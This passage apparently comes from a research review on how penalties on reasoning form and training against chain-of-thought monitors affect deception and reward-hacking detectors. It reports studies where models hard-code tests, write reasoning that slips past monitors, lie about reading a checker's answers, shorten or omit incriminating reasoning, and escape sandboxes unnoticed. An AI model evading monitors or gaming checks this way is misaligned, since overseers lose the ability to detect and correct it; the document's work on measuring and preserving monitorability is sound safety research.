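Training can also penalise the form of a model's reasoning, such as its length, its number of steps or how predictable its words are. The closest experiments use such signals to improve a model's maths, shorten its reasoning or stop reward hacking. None of them penalises entropy, predictability, effort or attention patterns as a sign of lying, but they do show what happens to such signals once a model earns reward from them.

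Penalising the form of a model's reasoning can do two kinds of harm. The first is that the targeted signal stops tracking deception. Suppose a model happened to use more capital letters when it was honest, so that counting capitals detected its lies with an AUROC of 0.9. If a developer rewarded capitals, the model would soon write everything in capitals, and the AUROC would fall to 0.5. A content-based monitor would still work, because "I'LL SAY THE TESTS PASSED" is just as incriminating in capitals. The second harm is that a penalty on one signal makes a different detector less accurate, and some penalties on form do this too.

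### How a length penalty can hide the content

One framework for predicting damage to content-based monitors divides the reward into an output reward, which depends only on the final answer (for example, whether code passes its tests), and a reasoning reward, which depends only on the text of the chain of thought. The output reward shapes the computation the model performs and the reasoning reward shapes the words it writes down, so the predicted damage depends on whether one text can satisfy both.

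| Relation | Definition | Example | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Text that scores well makes the model do computations that improve its answer | Rewarding sound reasoning steps | Better |
| Orthogonal | Some text scores well and also describes the needed computation accurately | Rewarding capital letters | None |
| In conflict | Text that scores well cannot describe the needed computation | Rewarding a hack but penalising any mention of it | Worse |

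The researchers who proposed the framework tested it on a task unrelated to lying. A model has to follow a sequence of coin flips and report the coin's final state, and a monitor checks whether the reasoning is about coins. The model needs its written reasoning to keep track of the coin through the sequence. The researchers then penalised the length of that reasoning.

A made-up example shows the conflict. Without the penalty, the model might write, "The coin starts on heads. Ann turns it over, so it shows tails. Bob leaves it alone, so it still shows tails. Cleo turns it over, so it shows heads." It could shorten this to "H, T, T, H", or further to "0110". All three versions contain the same sequence of states, so the model can get the right answer from any of them. But a monitor can't determine from "0110" alone whether the digits stand for coins, switches or something else.

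In the experiment, the length penalty pushed the model into abbreviations that left the subject of its reasoning ambiguous, even though the penalty did not depend on content and nothing in the reward favoured secrecy. In a second task, where the monitor looked for reasoning about a backdoor in code, monitorability also collapsed under conflicting rewards but stayed high under aligned and orthogonal ones. Conflicting rewards were harder to optimise, apparently because current models strongly tend to write down the steps they use. A weak or brief penalty might therefore do little damage.

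A length penalty doesn't have to conflict with the task. If a model repeats itself, a mild penalty can remove the repetition and leave readable steps, so the penalty is orthogonal by the definition above. A penalty ten times as strong might leave room only for codes, so developers who shorten reasoning to save money could accidentally weaken their content-based monitors.

The framework is less useful for predicting whether the penalised signal itself survives. The reward for capitals is orthogonal, so it leaves the content-based monitor intact, but it makes the count of capitals useless. An entropy penalty could work in the same way, because a model can openly plan to lie in predictable, low-entropy English, such as "I'll tell the user that everything is fine".

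### Rewards for confidence

If a detector treats improbable wording as a sign of deception, a penalty based on it rewards the model for being sure of its words. Some researchers already train models on their own confidence, because it lets them improve reasoning without an answer key. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare several such rewards. One is the average log-probability of the response's $T$ tokens:

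$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the average token probability that Asad and colleagues calculate to look for deception, apart from the logarithm. The signal is purely distributional. Experiments with it are about the closest evidence available on an entropy penalty, though they measure correctness rather than honesty.

He and colleagues argue that all rewards of this type sharpen the model's initial preferences. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and each round of training multiplies the odds of the more common answer by $e$, or about 2.7. Over three rounds, the share of A rises from 60% to 80%, 92% and then 97%. This is an improvement if A is correct, but if A is wrong, the model makes the error more often and with more confidence, so low confidence can no longer be used to detect it.

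In their experiments, every method based on the model's own confidence or agreement with itself first improved performance and then made it worse. The timing of this collapse depended mainly on how well the original model's confidence matched correctness, and less on engineering choices. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse, even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong. If the same mechanism applies to honesty, an entropy penalty would reinforce the model's dominant tendency, whether honest or dishonest. It would also make the remaining lies more confident, and so harder for an entropy-based detector to catch.

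The exact reward formula determines which shortcut is easiest. Another reward in the comparison multiplies the token probabilities, so it falls with every additional token. At 0.9 per token, a ten-token response scores 0.35 and a hundred-token response scores 0.00003, so the model has a strong incentive to write less. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive, but the model can then raise its score by adding text to which it assigns high probability.

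Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, saw a model do this. Their reward, self-certainty, measures how far each next-token distribution $p_t$ is from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability:

$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t)$$

The reward is zero when the model gives every possible next token equal probability, and it grows as the model concentrates probability on fewer tokens. Trained with only this reward, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on a set of 500 maths problems. Training it with the correct answers instead raised its score to 63.6%.

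That run used the model being trained to calculate self-certainty. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model instead, the reward failed after about 100 updates because the model had learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This extra text was easy for the frozen copy to predict, so it raised average self-certainty, but responses became much longer and accuracy on the original problems collapsed. This didn't happen when the current model was used to calculate the reward.

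Unlike in Goodfire's hallucination experiment, the frozen copy gave no protection here, because the exploit was in the text. Zhao and colleagues think the other version stayed stable because the scorer changed along with the model. He and colleagues would probably expect that version to collapse eventually too, since the methods in their experiments differed only in when they collapsed.

A changing scorer can also make a detector's fixed threshold unreliable. After training, Zhao and colleagues' model was more confident overall, in both its right and wrong answers. Self-certainty still ranked right answers above wrong ones, and did so better than in the model trained on correct answers. As with some of the probes, a threshold set before training could fail even though the ranking still worked.

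When Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty as a loss and let the gradient pass through it, the model exploited the reward and its performance collapsed, even without a frozen scorer. This matches the results with probes.

A separate check on correctness can limit these problems. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that optimisation can make confidence a poor guide to correctness, and it distinguishes rewards based on confidence alone from methods that use entropy but keep a separate correctness signal. *OPERA* (2026) rewards a reasoning step for lowering the perplexity of the known correct answer. A step that lowers it from 4 to 2 is rewarded, while a sentence such as "I am thinking very hard" should earn nothing. This plausibly discourages padding, but it requires an answer key. The equivalent for deception would be a record of what the model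 really believes, and a developer who had one would have little need for entropy to detect lies.

### A penalty for leaps of logic

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed using predictability to keep models from reasoning in secret. As Ivanova and colleagues describe the proposal, which inspired their detector, training would encourage the larger model to reason in steps that a smaller model can predict. One simple version would subtract the small model's average surprise from the reward:

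$$R(x,y) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log q_t$$

The average is the logarithm of the perplexity in Ivanova and colleagues' detector, where $q_t$ is again the small model's probability for the token that came next. Ideally, a model that used to jump to its conclusion would write out the missing steps, giving a content-based monitor more to read. The penalty would then be aligned, in the framework's terms.

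But a model could also dilute the leap. Suppose the small model gave a probability of 0.5 to each of 99 tokens in a response and 0.001 to one more, where the leap occurs. The average surprise is 0.76. If the larger model adds 100 tokens of boilerplate, each with probability 0.99, the average falls to 0.38 and the leap is still there. This is much like the solved problem in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, where the scorer was also a fixed model scoring text it hadn't written. Penalising only the most surprising token would prevent dilution, but it would also penalise unusual names, large numbers and original ideas.

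A model could instead cover the gap with a plausible step that played no part in its decision. Ivanova and colleagues warn that optimisation pressure could lead models to pretend they are reasoning continuously. A smooth but false explanation would lower the penalty and might also mislead a content-based monitor.

In their own measurements, the small model predicted reasoning with the backdoor passages removed more easily, on average, than reasoning that discussed the backdoor openly, though less easily than honest reasoning. A perplexity penalty would therefore be highest when a model wrote openly about its backdoor, and the model could lower the penalty by deleting those passages while keeping the backdoor. The further danger is that this penalty would have much the same effect as penalising incriminating thoughts, even though perplexity ignores meaning.

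The individual scores overlapped heavily, so the incentive might be weak. It also depends on the small model assigning a low probability to discussion of a backdoor. If the prompt mentioned a backdoor, or the small model had been trained on many similar texts, open discussion would be less surprising and training would penalise it less.

### Rewards for the number of steps

Researchers have used structural signals in rewards for maths, where they usually want more reasoning. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had the language model Kimi K2 write 50 reward functions. They tested each by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on grade-school maths problems. They kept three basic rewards, for correct answers and the right format, throughout.

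The best of the 50 counted non-empty lines in the model's reasoning without checking what they contained. It gave 3 points for three or more lines, 2 for two lines and 1 for one, and took away a point if the reasoning was missing. The model trained with it solved 64.9% of the test problems, compared with 43.8% for one trained on the basic rewards alone.

A model could earn all three points by inserting line breaks into nonsense, so Ahmadi and colleagues audited the trained model's output. The model wrote 6.13 lines on average, about twice the threshold of three. Correct answers had more lines than incorrect ones (6.47 versus 5.51) and a higher density of arithmetic. Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support the simplest padding explanation, that the model adds empty steps to reach the threshold.

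The audit can't rule out subtler padding. Its averages would be the same if the model needed 3.47 lines for the problems it got right and 2.51 for those it got wrong, and added three lines of filler to each. An average well above the threshold doesn't rule out padding either, because overshooting would help a model whose output length varies stay above the threshold. Nor does more arithmetic prove that the arithmetic led to the answer, since a model can write a calculation after it has reached the answer.

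Finding out what the step reward changed would require a line count from a model trained without it, because comparing correct and incorrect answers from the same model can't show this. Such a baseline is especially important with GRPO, which learns only from reward differences within a group of responses. If all four responses to a problem have at least three lines, each gets 3 points and the step reward doesn't affect which response training favours. The reward may have mattered mainly early in training, by teaching the model to write any reasoning at all.

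The large gain in accuracy suggests that the reward was roughly aligned with the task, since small models often need written steps to do maths. The gain is weak evidence about deception, because Ahmadi and colleagues didn't measure lying, and a model can spread a misleading explanation over six lines as easily as an honest one. *TRACE* (2026), a score for the structure of arguments that shares only its name with the effort measure, also encouraged longer reasoning during training. A small model improved when it was rewarded both for correct answers and for writing more than 30 sentences, but one can't tell from this how much the length contributed.

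Some of the 50 reward functions penalised the form of the reasoning, and three of these sharply lowered the F1 score. The basic rewards alone gave an F1 of 0.609. Adding "thinking_length_range" lowered it to 0.172, "thinking_no_answer_leak" to 0.105, and "efficiency_vs_accuracy" to 0.059. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute the drops to large penalties that applied whether or not the answer was correct, and that dominated training before the model had found any good responses.

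### A penalty on energy loss

Some penalties use measurements from inside the network without training a probe on labelled lies. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, add up the absolute values of the activations that enter a layer and subtract the same sum for those that leave it:

$$\Delta E = \lVert h^{\text{in}} \rVert_1 - \lVert h^{\text{out}} \rVert_1$$

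If $(3, -4, 2)$ enters a layer and $(2, -3, 1)$ leaves it, the absolute values sum to 9 and 6, so the energy loss is 3. Miao and colleagues measure this loss at the network's final layer and average it over the tokens of a response.

They studied models trained on a reward model's scores. As training went on, energy loss rose, and it rose most in responses that exploited the reward model. These responses weren't lies. They were typically repetitive or excessively cautious, and paid too little attention to the user's request. The new reward subtracts any change in energy loss from its value in the model before reinforcement learning:

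$$\hat r(y \mid x) = r(y \mid x) - \eta\,\big|\Delta E_{\text{before}}(x) - \Delta E_{\text{now}}(x)\big|$$

With $\eta = 0.2$, a rise in energy loss from 3 to 8 would cost one point.

The penalty worked well on the behaviour it targeted. With Llama 3 8B and a set of general instructions, GPT-4 preferred the responses of the model trained with the penalty in 68% of cases and those of a model trained without it in 12%. Against a model trained with a KL penalty, the figures were 51% and 20%. A penalty on response length made training more stable but didn't stop the later decline, partly because length doesn't capture excessive caution.

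GPT-4 also identified far fewer exploitative responses from models trained with the energy-loss penalty. Miao and colleagues checked this with InfoRM, a separate method that identifies such responses as outliers in a reward model's internal representation, and again found fewer. InfoRM was a held-out detector, not part of the penalty, so this result makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to lower its energy loss.

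The main experiments don't show whether energy loss would still identify the exploitative responses that remain after training. The penalty pulls every response towards the original model's energy loss, so the surviving exploits are likely to have ordinary values. Energy loss could therefore be a poor detector after training, even if it is a good training penalty.

Miao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the penalty. They prove an upper limit on how much information a response $Y$ can carry about the prompt $X$:

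$$I(X;Y) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E + \alpha)^2\big] + \log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$$

They argue that higher energy loss lowers this limit, as long as the loss stays below a threshold of $-\alpha$. But by their definition, $\alpha$ is minus the average energy loss, so the squared term is the variance of the energy loss. If energy loss rose equally for every prompt and $\sigma$ stayed the same, the limit would not change. A lower limit also doesn't guarantee that a response is less relevant. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

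The same formula limits the entropy of the output, and Miao and colleagues interpret their penalty as a way to stop entropy from falling too far. A penalty on improbable wording would push entropy down. If both interpretations are right, the two penalties would partly counteract each other.

### Gradient fingerprints as a filter

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate internal signal to decide which responses a model should learn from. For a prompt and a piece of reasoning, the researchers calculate the gradient of the reasoning's log-probability, which is the direction to change the model's weights to make that reasoning more likely. They hypothesise that copying an answer and working it out involve different computations, and so produce different gradients even when the texts look alike.

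The full gradient is far too large to store for every response, so Wang, Pham and colleagues choose the five layers that change the model's representation most and attach a small set of extra weights to each. The fingerprint is the gradient for those weights only, compressed with a fixed random matrix and scaled to length 1.

A standard clustering method, K-means, then sorts the fingerprints into two groups. A strong language model reads the 16 responses closest to the centre of each group and decides which group consists of hacks. The method is thus not entirely non-semantic, although it needs a reader for only 32 responses. If $d^-$ is a fingerprint's squared distance from the centre of the hacking group and $d^+$ its squared distance from the other centre, the score is

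$$S = \frac{e^{-d^-}}{e^{-d^+} + e^{-d^-}}$$

Squared distances of 0.2 and 1.0 would give a score of 0.69, so the response would probably be a hack.

The researchers tested the method on maths and code with a leaked answer in the prompt, and on multiple-choice logic questions where a model could guess. On code and logic, fingerprints had an F1 of around 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE, the effort measure from Wang and colleagues. A content-based monitor scored 0.1 on code and 0.4 on logic. On maths, fingerprints detected hacking at the earliest stages of training, when the other two methods did poorly. Fingerprints became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because K-means tends to produce groups of similar size. Simple features such as the number of words or sentences didn't separate hacks from honest work.

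To suppress hacking, Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning before hacking had taken over. They sampled new responses, kept those with correct final answers, removed the ones a detector flagged as hacks, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. "Real" accuracy counts only answers that the model still gets right when the leaked answer is wrong. "Leaked" accuracy is its score when the correct answer is in the prompt. High leaked accuracy with low real accuracy is a sign of hacking.

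| Training | Maths, real | Maths, leaked | Code, real | Code, leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30.5% | 42.0% | 19.6% | 49.5% |
| More reinforcement learning, no filter | 5.7% | 67.9% | 16.2% | 81.9% |
| Fine-tuning, random selection | 32.0% | 45.8% | 15.9% | 54.6% |
| Fine-tuning, TRACE filter | 35.0% | 47.1% | 15.4% | 67.2% |
| Fine-tuning, fingerprint filter | 37.1% | 45.7% | 23.3% | 32.8% |

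The fingerprint filter gave the best real accuracy on both tasks, but a model trained without any leaks did much better, with 48.4% on maths and 36.5% on code. On the logic questions, the fingerprint filter raised accuracy from 45.6% to 53.5%, compared with 50.4% for the TRACE filter and 48.3% for random selection.

This was much milder pressure than a reinforcement learning penalty. The filter chose the training data once, so the model had no chance to try new hacks and learn which ones passed. Some hacks still got through. On maths, 12% of the responses kept by the fingerprint filter failed the test for real accuracy. If a developer repeated the process many times, the model would keep practising the hacks that the filter missed, much as in reinforcement learning. The main results cover the model's accuracy after fine-tuning but not the detector's, so they don't show whether fingerprints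 can still identify hacks in the new model. The original clusters might no longer work, though a developer could fit new ones.

The TRACE filter is the closest thing to a training result for a structural signal. It helped on maths, even though only 71% of the responses it kept passed the test for real accuracy. On code, the model fine-tuned on the filtered responses relied on the leaked answers more than one trained on randomly selected responses, with leaked accuracy of 67.2% compared with 54.6%. The filter may have kept hacks that seemed to need a lot of reasoning and discarded genuine solutions to easy problems. Fine-tuning would then have taught the model the hacks TRACE is worst at detecting.

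## How do monitors that read the reasoning hold up under training?

A non-semantic detector is worth using if it loses less accuracy under training than a content-based monitor would under the same training. Content-based monitors are a demanding standard before training. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to a model's chain of thought outperform monitors that see only its actions, and that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor.

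Training can remove that advantage. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, OpenAI showed in 2025 that training against a chain-of-thought monitor can leave bad behaviour that the monitor no longer detects.

### Training against a monitor of the reasoning

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of training on a small scale. In their coding task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given two of a program's three tests and earned the task reward if its code passed both. It could write a general solution or hard-code the two answers, and the hidden third test helped tell these apart. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a few examples of hard-coding so that it would produce both kinds of solution. Another copy of the same model then monitored the training by reading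 the prompt and the reasoning, and the model being trained received a higher reward when the monitor judged that it wasn't cheating.

Hacking became less common for about 400 steps. Then the model learned to write reasoning that got past the monitor, and went back to hard-coding. The follow-up paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), examines one model produced by such training. Hacks made up 86.3% of its answers. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the hacks and 2.9% of the other answers, so a flag had become weak evidence that an answer was not a hack. The model often described a general solution in its reasoning, then wrote a program that hard-coded the tests.

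This is an extreme case, because the researchers picked this model for concealing its failures, and a monitor with 7 billion parameters is weak by current standards. A stronger monitor might have caught more, though the model would then have trained against that one.

More surprisingly, on two other tasks the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply when the model trained on the task reward alone. In one, the checker accepted any negative number as the answer to a hard maths problem, as in one of Wang and colleagues' tests of TRACE. In the other, the model had to translate a theorem into the proof-checking language Lean, and any statement that compiled earned the reward, even one that asserted nothing. The model wrote genuine-looking reasoning with correct intermediate steps, then gave an answer that used the loophole. Adding the monitor to the reward slowed the increase in hacking but made the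 hacking harder to detect.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always do this. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that training on automatically checked answers can make reasoning easier to monitor, although training on very hard problems brings almost no gain. Anwar and colleagues' maths task combined very hard problems with a loophole, which may explain why their result was worse.

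The gains in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* came with lower response entropy, more attention to the prompt and, often, less attention from the answer to the reasoning. Entropy and attention are two of the signals that non-semantic detectors use. Training that helps a content-based monitor could therefore make those detectors' thresholds out of date, even if the model has learned nothing about deception.

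### When a penalty on the answer changes the reasoning

A developer might try to protect the chain of thought by showing the detector only the final output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this can fail in two ways. One is that, because the same weights generate both the reasoning and the output, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise to producing safe-looking reasoning too.

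The other is that each output depends on the reasoning before it. Let $z$ be the reasoning and $o$ the output, with a detector score $s(o)$ that depends only on the output. The gradient from the DolusChat discussion then splits into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R - \lambda s(o)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, z)\big)\Big]$$

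The penalty multiplies both parts, including the one that controls how likely the reasoning is. Suppose the coding agent's report mentions its special case 80% of the time when its reasoning mentions it, and 20% of the time when its reasoning doesn't. If a detector subtracts one point for each report that mentions the special case, the average penalty is 0.8 points when the reasoning mentions it and 0.2 when it doesn't. Training therefore makes the agent less likely to mention the special case in its reasoning, even though no detector reads the reasoning.

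In early experiments on this spillover, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on small puzzles. In one, the model had to work out which objects would set off a device called a "detector", and it lost reward for using that word in its final explanation. In some runs, the word also disappeared from its reasoning. The penalty was a simple word filter, close to the non-semantic end of the scale, so spillover doesn't require a monitor that understands the text.

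In a more realistic experiment, researchers gave the model a terminal and a program that checked its answers. They altered the correct answers so that the model could succeed only by cheating, for example by reading the answer from the checking program, where it was stored under the name GROUND_TRUTH. Penalizing the model for writing "ground truth" in its output almost eliminated the phrase from its reasoning, but the model still read the answer from the program and succeeded as often as before.

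When the researchers replaced the word filter with a language model that judged whether the output mentioned reading the checker's code, these mentions declined in both places. Under this penalty, the model also began to lie about its cheating, reading the code and claiming in the same turn that it couldn't. Success fell by 11 percentage points in these runs, which could mean that hiding the method made the task harder. But one run with four times as much training reached 87%, above the 82.6% average of the shorter runs, so the drop may be temporary.

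These are toy tasks, and anyone who looked at the agent's commands would have seen it open the file. But they show that training can change the reasoning even when the detector isn't applied to it. Any statistic computed from the reasoning, such as word frequencies or perplexity, can change too, because spillover changes the text itself.

Each mechanism suggests a remedy. Using one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output removes the shared weights. In the word-filter experiment, this sometimes kept "detector" in the reasoning, but results varied a lot between runs. For the dependence of output on reasoning, one can drop the penalty from the reasoning's part of the gradient:

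$$R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \big(R - \lambda s(o)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, z)$$

The task reward still teaches the model to reason well, while the penalty changes only how it writes the output. If the reasoning and the output share weights, the penalty's effect can still generalise to the reasoning, so neither mitigation replaces the other. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* introduces a mitigation for each problem and reports that they gave a better trade-off between monitorability and task performance than regular training.

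### How much control do models have over their reasoning?

A model that can control what appears in its chain of thought could evade a monitor without ever being trained against it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported fairly reassuring results. The test has over 13,000 tasks, each pairing a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. Compliance rates for the thirteen models ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The paper behind the test, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 5% of the time with instructions like reasoning about genetics without the word "chromosome". Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

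Larger models and models that knew someone was monitoring them had somewhat more control. Longer reasoning reduced control. Reinforcement learning on maths cut one 7-billion-parameter model's score by more than a factor of ten.

However, a model that can't produce evasive reasoning on request can still learn to produce it more often in response to a penalty, because reinforcement learning only needs occasional examples to reward. OpenAI therefore warned that direct pressure on the chain of thought could still make it less monitorable. Such pressure may also make models better at controlling their reasoning on request. In a comment on *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, a post by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, one of the researchers behind the test guessed that Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored so high because Anthropic had put its reasoning under optimisation pressure.

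OpenAI's later documentation for GPT-6 Astra is less reassuring. It reports that the model can control its reasoning to reduce detection when it knows about the monitoring or is told to evade it. The Stack quotes the documentation as saying that Astra often produces "shorter CoTs that often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs". Tomek Korbak, who worked on the March study, called chain-of-thought monitoring a core part of OpenAI's safety strategy, with "no good substitute now".

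OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looks for the causes using two indirect measures of monitorability: how well models control their reasoning text, and how much they can do without written reasoning. Models that predict ordinary text better before reinforcement learning can do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over their reasoning text. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

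The finding on reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the March result. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards, and one small model trained only on maths is weak evidence for a general rule. The finding on text prediction matters more for the comparison with non-semantic detectors, because it means ordinary progress can weaken content-based monitors even when training doesn't penalise deception.

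In December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In the institute's tests, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is a shorter account of the same tests, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives several of the figures.

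*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks and estimates that the horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same team's earlier median forecast for 2028 was only 7 minutes.

This also worsens a weakness of TRACE and self-commitment latency, which can misclassify honest work as a shortcut when the work needs little written reasoning. A model that can do 40 minutes of honest maths without writing anything would have its answer ready at the earliest point where its reasoning is cut off, just like a model that copied the answer.

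AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The tests didn't measure how often models would do it unprompted.

In one of the report's tests, the monitor checked a model's actions without access to its reasoning. Researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. They tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of episodes, which aren't counted in the 45%, so about 16% of all episodes ended in an undetected escape. The result suggests that monitoring actions alone won't make up for less informative reasoning,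 but it isn't evidence that monitors that read the reasoning failed.

### Reasoning that graders saw by accident

Developers can train against the chain of thought without meaning to. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another language model, scores each response. To avoid training against the chain of thought, developers have to hide it from the grader, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have failed to hide it in some of their training.

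Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists two earlier cases. One was a separate error in Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The other was in Opus 4, where Anthropic seems not to have decided clearly whether to avoid such training. A reader's comment on the piece quotes a statement that the exposure was limited to computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments.

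Redwood Research argue that a careful developer would have caught the larger error. If 8% of the grader's inputs contain reasoning, a person who checks 100 at random has a 99.98% chance ($1 - 0.92^{100}$) of seeing at least one that does. The same check has only about a 1% chance of finding an error that affects 0.01% of samples. For rare errors, they suggest an automatic test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes. They also credit Anthropic with reporting the problem openly, and note that its safety case doesn't rely much on monitoring the chain of thought.

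The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several other released models. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's evidence on whether this grading made the reasoning harder to monitor. Graders gave similar scores with and without access to the reasoning, and a general measure of monitorability stayed about the same over the affected parts of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and again found no change in the measure. The reviewer writes that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the accidental grading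 would otherwise have caused.

The remaining concern is that training could suppress rare content in the reasoning. Suppose the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the responses scored by a grader that sees the reasoning, and the grader lowers the reward only there. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that grader scored 1.5% of responses, so the lower reward would affect 1.5 in 100,000 responses. (The review mistakenly gives 1.5 in 10,000.) The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning, and hence its average monitorability, stayed the same. The reviewer puts the chance that training suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%.

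Such a small share could still matter because of the size of the training run. OpenAI's comparison of graders isn't precise enough to exclude a 1% effect on scores. If the run contained ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess, then

$$0.01 \times 0.015 \times 10^{13} = 1.5 \times 10^9$$

so the pressure on the reasoning could have equalled that of training on 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI did run experiments with deliberate pressure on the reasoning, nearly all of them with more affected samples than any of the released models, and found that several properties of the text didn't change. Those properties may be slower to change than rare admissions.

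The reviewer thinks that spillover from graded outputs, or training on text from earlier models, could plausibly have done more damage than accidental grading. According to the earlier article on Anthropic, Claude models seem to put less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. Its co-author guesses that this is mostly because the distinction between thinking and output is blurred, which lets pressure on the output affect the reasoning.

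### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues propose to repair the chain of thought by training for monitorability directly, without a monitor or any labels for bad behaviour. They reward reasoning that is informative about the output. The measure is conditional mutual information:

$$I(O;Z \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(o \mid x, z)}{\pi(o \mid x)}\right]$$

The numerator is the probability of output $o$ given the prompt $x$ and the reasoning $z$, and the denominator is its probability given the prompt alone. The average is zero if the reasoning never changes the probability of any output. GRPO makes the denominator easy to estimate because it already samples a group of responses to each prompt. The estimate for each output is its average probability across all the reasoning in the group.

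Suppose a group has two responses from the coding agent, one that hard-codes the tests and one that solves the task. If the reasoning in each describes what the program will do, each program might have a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other's. The reward is then $\log(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.59. If both responses reason with the same vague remarks about divisors, each program has the same probability after either set of remarks, and the reward is $\log 1 = 0$.

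A monitor can't gain anything from reasoning that has no mutual information with the output. If $Y$ is the property to detect, such as whether the program cheats, and $\delta$ is the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt, then

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}$$

With mutual information of 0.02, for example, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. But $I(O;Z \mid X)$ can be high while $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ is zero, for instance if the reasoning reveals the program's variable names but nothing about whether the program cheats. The reward therefore encourages reasoning that is informative in general, but can't guarantee that it reveals what a monitor needs.

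In the first paper, Anwar and colleagues added this reward while also training against the monitor. The model unlearned hacking on the coding task, never started hacking on the maths task, and hacked less often on the Lean task. The monitor stayed accurate on coding and maths. On Lean, its accuracy already had little to do with mutual information.

The second paper tests whether the reward can repair models whose reasoning is already less informative. It adds a penalty for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, to keep the model from giving ordinary words a private meaning. The reward also focuses on the least informative reasoning instead of the average.

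The researchers first damaged three models in different ways. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty, which lowered a judge's rating of its reasoning on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The repair recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered less on other questions, as little as 24% on competition maths.

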